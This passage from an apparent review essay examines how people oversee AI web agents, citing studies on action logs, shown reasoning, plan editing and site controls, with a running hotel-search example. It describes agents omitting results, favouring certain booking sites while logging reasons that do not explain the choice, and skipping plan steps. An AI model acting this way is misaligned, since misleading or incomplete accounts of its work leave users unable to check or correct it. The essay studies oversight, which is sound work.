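Several of the wrong answers in the third study were of this second kind. The agent reported that no film starring Isabelle Adjani met a set of conditions, when *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. Asked which members of Apple's board had not held certain senior positions when they joined, it named one person and missed two. That answer would be wrong even if everything it reported about that person were true. When asked which investment fund had risen least, the agent chose one although another had risen less.

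The researchers did not publish results for each task, so we cannot tell whether participants missed these omissions more often than the one remaining error, a miscalculated saving on museum passes. But the examples show why following citations is not enough. One participant in the second study complained that with citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through," and pointed out that the web has many sources, not one source of truth.

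Participants asked for information that an ordinary log leaves out. Six of the 12 in the second study wanted help understanding when and why the agent had failed to find something. One preferred the requirements list because the other two formats had made the agent seem confident without grounds. Another wanted the agent to compare several options automatically, since a user may not know what is available and may "pick what you see first".

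Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that logs could summarise dead ends and that agents could try several routes to show the range of possible answers. They also recommend distinguishing requirements that the evidence contradicts from those for which the agent found no evidence. A hotel whose page says it has no lift is unsuitable for a traveller who needs one, but a hotel whose page doesn't mention lifts might be worth a phone call. An agent may drop both, and if the log listed both as "not suitable", the user would not see the difference.

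The list of assumptions is the most promising part of the design for overseeing sources. If it contained "Compared hotels from one booking site only", the traveller would learn about a limit that no individual action reveals. But someone has to recognise that this is an assumption. In these studies the researchers wrote the lists by hand, whereas an agent that favours a booking site without representing this as a decision would have nothing to list. Even with the researchers' lists, participants wanted more detail, and two became suspicious when a list was very short because they thought it had probably left something out.

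### What reading costs

Even a log with enough information is useful only if people read it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) examines two runs of Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents. One agent plans and directs the others, which browse the web, handle files, and write and run code.

In two runs, the agents gave wrong answers. The first question was which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log contained 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at four words a second. The second question, about a baseball player's statistics, took 71 messages and 6,368 words.

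Epperson and colleagues gave the two logs to six people who had computing backgrounds and experience with language models. The readers had 15 minutes for each log. They knew that the run had failed and what the right answer was, so they only had to find where the agents had gone wrong. They still spent about ten minutes reading before they tried any corrections.

They did find real causes. In the baseball run, the browsing agent had misread a table, the planning agent had not told it to sort the table first, and the agents had often used a more famous player's statistics instead. This is good evidence that a detailed log can help a skilled reader who already knows there is an error. Someone returning to a finished hotel search doesn't know whether there is one, and has to decide whether it is worth reading for half an hour to find out.

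The records are hard to check because they are long and, as Passi and Singh note, scattered across plans, actions, tools and the agent's memory. They add that users often cannot tell from these records why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy.

Much of a log is unnecessary for checking the answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 finished web-browsing runs by agents, which averaged 12.3 steps and 5.2 page visits. Two researchers marked every step a person would need to trace or verify the answer. These made up only 25% of the steps and 42% of the page visits. The rest were mainly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

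Zhang and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter. The system reopens each one as a live web page, restores the agent's search terms and filters, and highlights the evidence. In one example, an agent that was supposed to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in nearby Highland Park. A user could see the wrong location on the page and change it there without starting again.

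Fourteen people each checked four answers with the system and four others with an ordinary interface that had source links. Half the answers were wrong. Both interfaces included the step-by-step log. When participants reached the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the system and 168 seconds without it. They also rated the work as easier with the system. They reached the correct answer in 46 of 56 attempts with the system and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

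Live pages can make checking more complete as well as faster. A restored page of search results shows the apartments the agent did not choose, and the traveller could look through the nine rejected hotels in the same way. But Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to discard abandoned plans and blocked pages because they do not support the answer. If the agent had tried a second booking site and given up, the selected pages would not show this. These omissions make the log less tiresome to read, but they also remove some of what participants in the other studies had asked to see.

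### A wrong method behind an acceptable number

Reading the log can work very well under the right conditions. In the fruit-fly case that Passi and Singh describe, it showed that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group.

Unlike most participants in the log studies, the biologists who reviewed the laboratory's run had an agreed method to compare it with, so they could check whether the agent had followed that method. This is a much stricter test than the one participants applied when they called a process reasonable, which was whether they might have done something similar.

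A similar rule would have helped with the aquarium passes. Someone who had decided beforehand to accept only prices from the official website, and no estimates, would have had clear grounds to reject several of the runs. Without one, the participant who noticed the unofficial website had to decide on the spot whether it mattered.

Agreeing on a method does not expose every fault. In another task at the same laboratory, agents had to label each video frame to show whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python numbers list items from 0, while MATLAB numbers them from 1. An agent that moves data between the two languages without allowing for this can attach every label to the wrong frame, even though the code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

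The lead researcher therefore looks for patterns that correct data must show. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, he can tell without reading the whole log that an earlier step in the analysis went wrong. A single hotel search has no comparable pattern. If ten results come from three booking sites, the log doesn't show how many hotels from each site a fair selection would have kept.

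## Whether visible steps raise confidence more than accuracy

A log can make a traveller feel that they have supervised the selection of hotels even if it gives them no way to judge that selection. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their redesigned log, participants caught no more errors than with the ordinary log, but those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident.

Before search agents existed, psychologists and designers had described how visible steps can raise confidence more than accuracy. Visible effort, the presence of a reason and having controls can all make people more confident, and an agent's interface usually offers all three.

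### Effort, reasons and controls

In 2011, Ryan Buell and Michael Norton published experiments with mock travel and online dating websites. Some people waited for flight results behind a progress bar, while others watched the website list the sites it was searching and the fares it had found. Buell and Norton call showing customers the work a service is doing "operational transparency". People valued the service more when they could watch it work, and could even prefer a slow website that showed its effort to one that returned the same results instantly. The lines "Searching", "Found 10 results" and "Opened" in the Lisbon log might please the traveller in the same way, regardless of what the agent did with the ten results.

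People can also be persuaded by a reason that tells them nothing. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the person had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a bare request, and 94% agreed when the person added that they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the person said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier. Psychologists call such a reason placebic, because it has the form of an explanation but contains no information. When the person had 20 pages to copy, 24% agreed with or without the placebic reason, while 42% agreed when the person was in a rush. People seem to consider a reason more carefully when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

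Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice, and those who received empty explanations reported about as much trust in it as those who received real ones. The reason given in the Lisbon log, "Meets all four requirements", has some content, but it applies equally to the cheaper hotel the agent dropped, so it doesn't explain the choice.

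Langer had also studied the feeling of control. In an experiment she published in 1975, people bought $1 lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket later wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar effect in 2018 with settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked, and they often blamed themselves when the feed was not what they expected.

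An agent's pause button works, but it may make a traveller feel in control of the agent's choice between booking sites, which the button cannot affect.

These experiments measured satisfaction, trust and compliance. They make it plausible that a log reassures people without informing them, but they don't show that people with a log judge an agent's work less accurately. To test that, researchers need to include outputs they know are wrong, then count how often people accept those and how often they accept the right ones.

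### Confidence after a missed defect

Dissanayake and colleagues planted such errors in their coding experiment. Each of the 36 participants completed six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it had a blatant defect, which failed the checks and triggered a comment naming the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After each task, they rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.

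The participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. They then saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their confidence was still almost as high after a failure (3.94) as after a success (4.22).

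Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. A rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. A company would therefore learn very little by asking each user once how carefully they had checked.

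Nearly everyone did check something. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest loss came at the second stage, where participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. An example without a refund would not reveal this defect, but a $40 charge followed by a $40 refund would, because the code would return $40 instead of $0. One participant who relied on the tests and the automatic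 checks said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

Participants who knew more about programming fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people don't seem to become good overseers just by using agents often.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that immediately followed a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so this evidence is weak.

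The experiment varied the defect but not the display, so it cannot show that a display caused the misplaced confidence. It does show how easily a passing check reassures people. Following the citation to confirm free cancellation is a similar check, because it passes whether or not the agent dropped a cheaper hotel.

### Showing the reasoning or hiding it

Three experiments compared people who saw an AI system's reasoning with people who did not. In all three, the reasoning was text in which a model worked towards an answer or argued for one. Participants did not see an agent's actions, such as queries and page visits, and did not have to judge a choice of sources.

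In the largest, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula determined who was worth hiring:

log-odds of "hire" = constant + education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

Each additional point for personality fit multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, compared with 2.7 for education and 3.3 for experience. The AI never saw the personality score, although it was the most informative. Participants saw it only in the second 20 of their 40 decisions, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. For every candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned money for each correct decision.

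One group saw only an animation with the words "AI is thinking". Another saw a brief line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that reached the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, participant knew more | Gain in accuracy from knowing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
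| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups sensibly agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked, but the groups that saw reasoning still followed its advice more often. The difference between 77.3% and 81.7% is less than one decision in 20, though with this many participants it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Brief reasoning had about as much effect as extensive reasoning. People may respond to the presence of reasons more than to their content, as they did in the photocopier study, or the brief version may have contained everything that persuaded them.

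The gain in the last column can shrink because people do worse in the second phase or because they do better in the first. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when participants and the AI had the same information. Part of the smaller gain may come from this higher starting point, and the rest from people giving up their own correct judgements. The traveller would run a similar risk if they remembered that the street outside a recommended hotel has steps, which its listing does not mention.

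How often people agree with an AI does not by itself show whether they are being misled, because the AI is often right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore had each participant judge four right and four wrong answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school, and the researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but not easily solve the problem. They assigned 25 people to each of five displays.

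The full reasoning was the text that the model, DeepSeek R1, generated before answering. A second model summarized it, and this summary is closer to what large AI companies show their users. A third model wrote the arguments afterwards, either for the answer only or on both sides.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
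| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers measures how well people told them apart. Someone who accepted answers at random would score zero.

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so people who saw it distinguished the two just as well as people who saw arguments on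 both sides.

The researchers' main measure points the same way:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

False trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw only the answer, and lower with every kind of explanation. It was 41.9% with the full reasoning and 40.9% with arguments on both sides.

Arguments on both sides still had one advantage, because they produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is promising but uncertain. Each group made at most 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even if all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about

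√(0.54 × 0.46/100 + 0.47 × 0.53/100) = 0.07, or 7 points,

which is as large as the difference itself.

Participants' sense of being helped was misleading. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards. The figure for the full reasoning was 56.5%. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. They judged more accurately when the reasoning seemed unhelpful because most of the answers behind it were wrong, so reasoning that seems muddled can evidently serve as a warning.

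*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success for explanations. It studies trust between members of an online community, not trust in AI. Twenty volunteers used a diagram of who trusted whom to estimate how much one member trusted another. They answered 12 questions twice, once with a language model's step-by-step reasoning and once without. With the reasoning, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%, so they had good reason to feel surer.

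Wang and colleagues removed the model's final answer from the explanation, so the volunteers had to use the reasoning to reach their own answer, which probably mattered a great deal. The volunteers were also new to the task, and the reasoning could teach them how to do it. But the three models that wrote the explanations were right only about two thirds of the time on 1,000 pairs of members from the same community, so some explanations may well have led to a wrong answer. The researchers averaged the results over all explanations, so the results don't show whether the volunteers noticed when this happened.

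### Understanding the reasoning and judging the answer

A better layout might help people judge raw reasoning that is long and untidy. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) turned a model's reasoning into two kinds of interactive diagram, which group the steps into phases such as exploring a solution and verifying it. Eighteen people used both diagrams and the plain text. All three versions contained the reasoning, so the experiment did not test the effect of showing it rather than hiding it.

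The diagrams helped people understand what the model had done. Participants wrote better summaries of its strategy with the diagrams than with the text. When they estimated how much of the reasoning was verification, they were typically off by 0.3 percentage points with the diagrams and 14.6 with the text, though the diagrams displayed that share directly. Participants also found the work easier with the diagrams.

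They did not get better at judging whether the final answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 were right with the plain text, 17 with one diagram and 16 with the other. The questions were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement. In one, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the reader can find the total without consulting the reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the display helps with answers that are hard to verify, where people might need it.

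A few participants became more doubtful when they saw the model hesitate and recheck itself, but most trusted the model more as they came to understand it. One told Felder and colleagues that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result". Trusting the model on that basis was reasonable for these questions, but it would be riskier for a hotel search.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, set a harder test of layout by planting errors in the reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then altered a step in some of the solutions, for example by changing a calculation, and had fifty people look for the error.

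The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out. With this format, people reported an error in 19.2% of the error-free solutions and, when there was an error, identified the faulty step 57.1% of the time. With plain step-by-step reasoning, those figures were 7.7% and 95.5%. A plan at the top can make reasoning look well organised without making a faulty step easier to find.

Thirteen people preferred the plan and 11 preferred the plain steps, a tiny difference. The false alarm rates are also based on few judgements, because each person saw each format only once in this part of the experiment. Two false alarms in 26 sound solutions would give 7.7%, and five would give 19.2%. The gap in finding the faulty step is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

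Lim and colleagues found that the format participants rated highest for reliance and ease of understanding, plain step-by-step reasoning, was also the one in which they found errors best. Another format, which splits a problem into smaller ones, got the most votes for supporting critical evaluation. People using it raised the most false alarms (20.8%), but they found the right step 90.5% of the time.

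### When evidence lowers trust

More detail does not always make people more trusting. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that breaks an AI-written answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from research papers. The display marks claims that the papers do not support and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it to edit a short AI-written text about four papers on Mars exploration. They also edited a text with an ordinary display, in which source links opened the relevant passage.

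On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the language model averaged 4.22 with the ordinary display and 3.68 with the detailed one. The detailed evidence thus had the opposite effect to the reasoning in the hiring experiment. Participants' confidence in their own edited text hardly changed (4.27 and 4.05), and neither did their reliance on the AI's draft, which the researchers calculated from the edits:

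reliance = 1 − (word changes needed to turn the draft into the final text / number of words in the longer text)

If a draft has 200 words and a participant replaces 50 of them, reliance is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. The averages were 0.73 with the ordinary display and 0.75 with the detailed one. (The formula ignores common words such as "the".)

Martin-Boyle and colleagues see a gap between trust and behaviour. They suggest that participants had less effort left for editing because they had to learn a new interface in limited time, and participants did rate the detailed display as less usable. But the number of edits is an imperfect measure of oversight, because someone who checks every claim and finds them all supported should change nothing, and heavy rewriting can introduce new mistakes. The researchers did not score the final texts for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower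 trust was justified or led to better texts.

Both displays gave people access to the sources and differed only in how detailed the evidence was, so the comparison doesn't show how much ordinary source links help. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues that tested this more directly. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong answers. Palod and colleagues, who cite the same work, report that visible inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers.

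### What makes a display informative

The refund example suggests testing any line in a log by whether it would look different if the agent had made a mistake. The failed check on a blatant defect meets this test, as does a source link if the page behind it can contradict the claim. A green tick that repeats the agent's own account does not. An explanation written only to support an answer also tends to fall short, since a model can usually produce some justification for a wrong answer.

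One way to get a display that passes is to ask the agent for the case against its answer. The results from Palod and colleagues weakly support this approach, but the criticism has to be specific. "Other hotels may also suit you" would be true of every hotel search, so it tells the traveller nothing about this one. "A hotel at €120 on another site meets the same four requirements" gives the traveller something to check. The agent could write that sentence only if it had noticed the other hotel and treated it as a serious alternative.

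Tidying up the displayed reasoning may also make wrong answers harder to spot. People seem to treat hesitation, contradictions and muddled steps as signs of trouble, and a smooth summary can remove them. In the comparison of five displays, people told right from wrong answers somewhat better with the full reasoning than with its summary, though the groups were too small for the result to be conclusive. A short display could leave out routine steps while still showing the agent's doubts.

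The order in which people see things may matter too, but asking users to form their own view before they see the agent's may not stop them from anchoring on it. The hiring managers did this for every candidate, and the AI's reasoning still drew them towards its view. Wang and colleagues went further by withholding the model's answer, which left people to do the last step themselves. That can work for a puzzle, but a traveller who still has to pick the hotel may see little point in using an agent.

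Even a display with all these features would need testing on the choice of sources. The detailed evidence display comes closest, because it lists claims that an answer left out, but those claims come only from four papers that the researchers chose beforehand. A similar display for the Lisbon search could show that the agent ignored a late-cancellation fee on the Miradouro Azul's page, but not that it ignored another hotel.

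The logged reason for choosing the Miradouro Azul would be the same whether the comparison was fair or biased. The traveller would learn more from a line such as "Not selected: €120 a night, booking site B, meets all four requirements". It wouldn't prove that the booking site caused the rejection, but the traveller would have a reason to question the rejection and a listing to open.

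## What users can do to change an agent's choice of sources

If the log listed the rejected €120 hotel, the traveller could book the room without the agent. That would solve the problem for this trip, but the agent would probably treat the same booking site the same way in the next search. To change that, the traveller needs a control that affects how the agent chooses between hotels, and many of the available controls affect something else.

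The table starts with controls over the run as a whole and ends with control over the comparison between hotels.

| Control | What it changes in the hotel search | What it leaves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping or taking over the run | Whether the run continues, and who takes the next step | How it treats each booking site when it resumes |
| Approving an action | Whether it books the Miradouro Azul | Which hotels it compared before asking |
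| Editing the plan | Which searches and comparisons it sets out to make | Which of the ten results it opens or drops |
| Allowing or blocking sites | Which sites' hotels can appear at all | The choice between hotels on the remaining sites |
| Stating how to weigh sources | The instructions the model reads before choosing | Whether its choice follows them |
| Changing the ranking | The rule that puts one hotel above another | Which hotels the search found, and the facts it collected about them |

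Users of OpenAI's deep research can edit the plan and interrupt the run. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025 with approval requests and an option for users to take over the browser. Magentic-UI, the research agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, combines plan editing, browser takeover and approval requests. Users can also tell any agent that accepts a written request how to weigh sources, although the model may not comply.

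### Stopping a run and approving an action

Users' most direct control is to take over the browser. At 14:02:31 the traveller could do this, open the €120 hotel and let the agent continue from there. The agent would then consider that one hotel, provided the traveller already knew about it, but it would still treat the booking site the same way.

Approval requests come later in the run. Magentic-UI asks for approval before an action it cannot reverse, but the Lisbon agent only recommends a hotel, so it would have no such action to ask about. If it could also make bookings, it might ask whether to reserve the Miradouro Azul for €130 a night. Refusing would protect the traveller from an unwanted payment, but the agent would then look for another hotel with the same preferences, and it could not learn from the refusal alone what had gone wrong.

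### Editing the plan

Users can edit an agent's plan early enough to affect which sources it looks at. In an example from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, someone buying tickets to local museums can change Magentic-UI's plan so that the agent favours the museums' official websites over third parties. The Lisbon traveller could add "search two booking sites" or "check the price on each hotel's own website".

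Such a step could bring in hotels that the original search would have missed. It would not determine which hotels the agent keeps, because a single line such as "compare the results and recommend one" covers all the filtering. The agent may also skip the new step, as coding agents often skip parts of their plans.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what people gain from this kind of involvement. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight, in a simulated environment. One group could edit the agent's plan before the run. Another could check each step during the run and accept it, comment on it or replace it. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

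Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The researchers wanted to know whether that trust was calibrated, meaning that people trusted good plans and distrusted flawed ones:

calibrated trust = (fully correct plans trusted + flawed plans distrusted) / all plans

Three of the six tasks began with a flawed plan, so someone who trusted all the original plans would score 0.5. All four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, at most 21% of participants distrusted any given flawed plan. The option to edit did not reliably improve participants' judgement.

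Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so people ignoring the controls does not explain this result. On average, the plans got slightly worse, falling from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Editing helped with the currency task, where the agent had put two transactions into one step and would have carried out only one of them. But it lowered the average rating of plans that were already perfect from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

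The task closest to the Lisbon search was a trip to Japan that included finding hotels for at most 10,000 yen a night. The agent's plan was correct, but during the run it often picked a suggested itinerary that did not match the request. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

| | Agent carried out the steps alone | User could check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 6% | 23% |
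| User could edit the plan | 3% | 22% |

Checking each step helped because participants could see the itinerary and compare it with the request, but editing the plan did not help because the fault was not in the plan. A biased choice of hotel is also a fault in selecting between options, so editing the plan probably would not help there either. Step-by-step checking looks more promising, but over three quarters of the participants who had it still ended up with a wrong result. They also had an easier fault to find than the Lisbon traveller does, because the wrong itinerary visibly conflicted with the request.

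Checking each step did not clearly raise success across all six tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The findings about people, particularly their readiness to trust a plausible plan, are likely to stay relevant for longer.

### Changing one step at a time

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) took step-by-step control further. They watched eight people use a simple prototype, then built Pista, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel. Before it starts, Pista lists the requirements and decisions it has inferred from the request, such as how to handle missing values, and the user can edit the list. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps.

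At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells involved. They can ask a question or request a change to that step alone. If the change affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old one, so the user can compare the two results.

Sixteen people used Pista for one financial task and an ordinary version of the same agent for another. The ordinary version made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Participants described several errors they believed they would have missed in a later review. One noticed a decision about conditional formatting, which colours cells according to their values, and said they would not have thought to check it. Five said the list of requirements helped them notice discrepancies they would otherwise have missed. One of the five said the output would have been zero if they had not gone back to look.

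These are participants' own guesses about what they would have missed, but they can be partly checked against the results with the ordinary agent. Sessions averaged 2.12 identified issues with Pista and 1.75 without it, a small difference, and the counts include issues that the software pointed out. Participants met 53% of the task requirements with Pista and 50% without it, so finding slightly more problems barely improved the finished spreadsheets.

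Pista made corrections easier. Requests to change one step averaged 13 words, compared with 28 for a new prompt to the ordinary agent. Participants also explained more fully what the agent had done. But one participant said they trusted Pista more and so did not feel the need to check as thoroughly.

A search agent could pause in the same way after reading the ten results and show which hotels it was about to keep. The traveller could then restore the €120 hotel before the agent continued. Branching might be even more useful, because the traveller could rerun the selection with the sites' names and addresses hidden and see whether the agent still chose the Miradouro Azul. One changed result would not prove a preference, since a model's answers can vary from one run to the next, but it would give the traveller a reason to look at both hotels.

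The comparison with spreadsheets has a limit. Pista displays the formula that produces the numbers, so a user who understands it knows how the result came about. An agent choosing a hotel has no such formula. It can at most display a reason in words, and the model may have chosen the hotel for a different reason.

### Allowing and blocking sites

If software outside the model removes every result from a blocked site, the model cannot choose that site. A blocklist enforced this way is therefore more dependable than a written request to avoid the site. Whether it makes the selection fairer depends on which sites the user lists.

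If the traveller allowed only Booking.com and Expedia, the agent could still strongly favour one over the other. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models that Song and colleagues tested, had a preference score of +21 points for Booking.com and −18 for Expedia, one of the largest gaps. Allowing only one site would eliminate any preference between sites, but it would also exclude every hotel listed only elsewhere. Blocking Booking.com would stop the agent from favouring it, but might also remove the best hotel in Lisbon.

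Blocking some sites can make room for others. Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and Instagram supplied about 13% of the accommodation results in Song and colleagues' searches, and all 12 models tended to avoid these sites. If the search service excluded them and filled the gaps, an average list of ten would gain at least one other page, perhaps a guesthouse's page that had ranked eleventh. If the software removed them only after the search, the list would be shorter.

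The traveller could also use site lists to compare sites fairly, by running a separate search on each booking site and comparing the winners themselves. The agent would have only one site in each run, so it could not favour another. Three sites would take three runs of about 45 seconds each, and the traveller would still have to make the final choice, which is part of the work they had hoped to avoid. The agent could also drop a good hotel in any run for other reasons, such as its position in the list.

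### Telling the agent what to prioritise

Giving an agent a written instruction takes less effort than running it several times, and it worked well in one experiment. Khan and colleagues had models choose between sellers offering the same product on Amazon, using 59,375 product records from France, Germany and the United States. The records included each seller's price, delivery promise and customer ratings. The researchers compared three prompts, which stated no priority, told the model to focus on price, or told it to focus on delivery time.

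Without a stated priority, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time. Telling it to focus on price raised this to 70%. Telling it to focus on delivery raised its choice of the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%, though price then had less influence on its choices. Users can therefore shift an agent's priorities by a useful amount with a simple instruction, but the model still passed over the cheapest seller 30% of the time when told to focus on price.

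The same researchers had much less success with news. When models chose between articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, one version of the prompt told them not to favour any source. The instruction did little to reduce the skew towards left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it.

Khan and colleagues see no contradiction between the two results. In the seller experiment, the instruction gave the model a preference to act on, whereas the instruction in the news experiment required it to disregard a preference it already had. An instruction to focus on price also gives the model something to compare, such as €120 and €130. "Do not favour any source" provides no other standard, and the model still has to decide which article is better while seeing the outlet's name.

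The seller result is also less encouraging because most Amazon sellers are not widely known, as the researchers note, so the models probably had little existing preference among them. The experiment shows that an instruction can change how much weight a model gives to price, but not that it can overcome a preference for Booking.com.

Other evidence suggests that stating requirements is often not enough. Song and colleagues told their agents to present every result that satisfied the request, but the agents still tended to choose a worse item from a favoured site over a better one from a disfavoured site. A traveller who asked for every suitable hotel might therefore still receive a list that reflected the agent's preferences among sites.

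### Correcting what the agent assumes about a source

Song and colleagues tried to change a more specific assumption, that a favoured shop is cheap when a listing gives no price. They tried adding the same suitable price to both products and also tested two instructions.

One told the model that a site's address has no relation to price, and the other told it that the disfavoured shop usually sells cheaply. The table shows how often each model chose the product from the favoured shop over an equally suitable one from the disfavoured shop. A model with no preference should choose the favoured shop's product about 50% of the time.

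| Model | No remedy | Same price added | Told that address and price are unrelated | Told that the disfavoured shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Telling the models that address and price were unrelated changed almost nothing, but the claim that the disfavoured shop was cheap reduced the preference in every model, by 7 to 23 points. This fits the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where models responded to a new priority but not to an instruction to drop an old one.

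The claim cut Qwen3.5-27B's odds of choosing the favoured shop from about 27:1 to about 3:1, but the model still chose that shop nearly three times out of four. Only GPT-5.4-nano came close to an even split.

Adding the price was the most effective remedy for Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B, while the claim about the disfavoured shop was the most effective for the other three models. The claim may have given the model a new reason to choose that shop, as well as correcting a mistaken belief about price.

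For this reason, the claim is a risky remedy. Song and colleagues point out that it offsets the agent's preference without removing the cause. The claim may also be false. If a traveller tells the agent that a neglected booking site is usually cheap, the result might be fairer in one search but worse in the next, when that site is more expensive and its listing shows no price.

Supplying facts is safer. The traveller could ask the agent to find the total price, step-free access and cancellation terms for all ten hotels before comparing any of them. The agent would then have fewer missing facts to guess from a site's reputation. It would have to open more pages, though, and some information might not be available. The benefit could also be small, as it was for Qwen3.5-27B. All these figures come from shopping, and no one has shown that they hold for hotels.

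### Changing the ranking itself

If ordinary software does the ranking, users don't have to rely on the model to follow their ranking instructions. The agent would collect facts about all ten hotels, and the software would remove those that failed a requirement and sort the rest by price. The €120 hotel would then appear above the €130 one, regardless of which site the model tends to pick.

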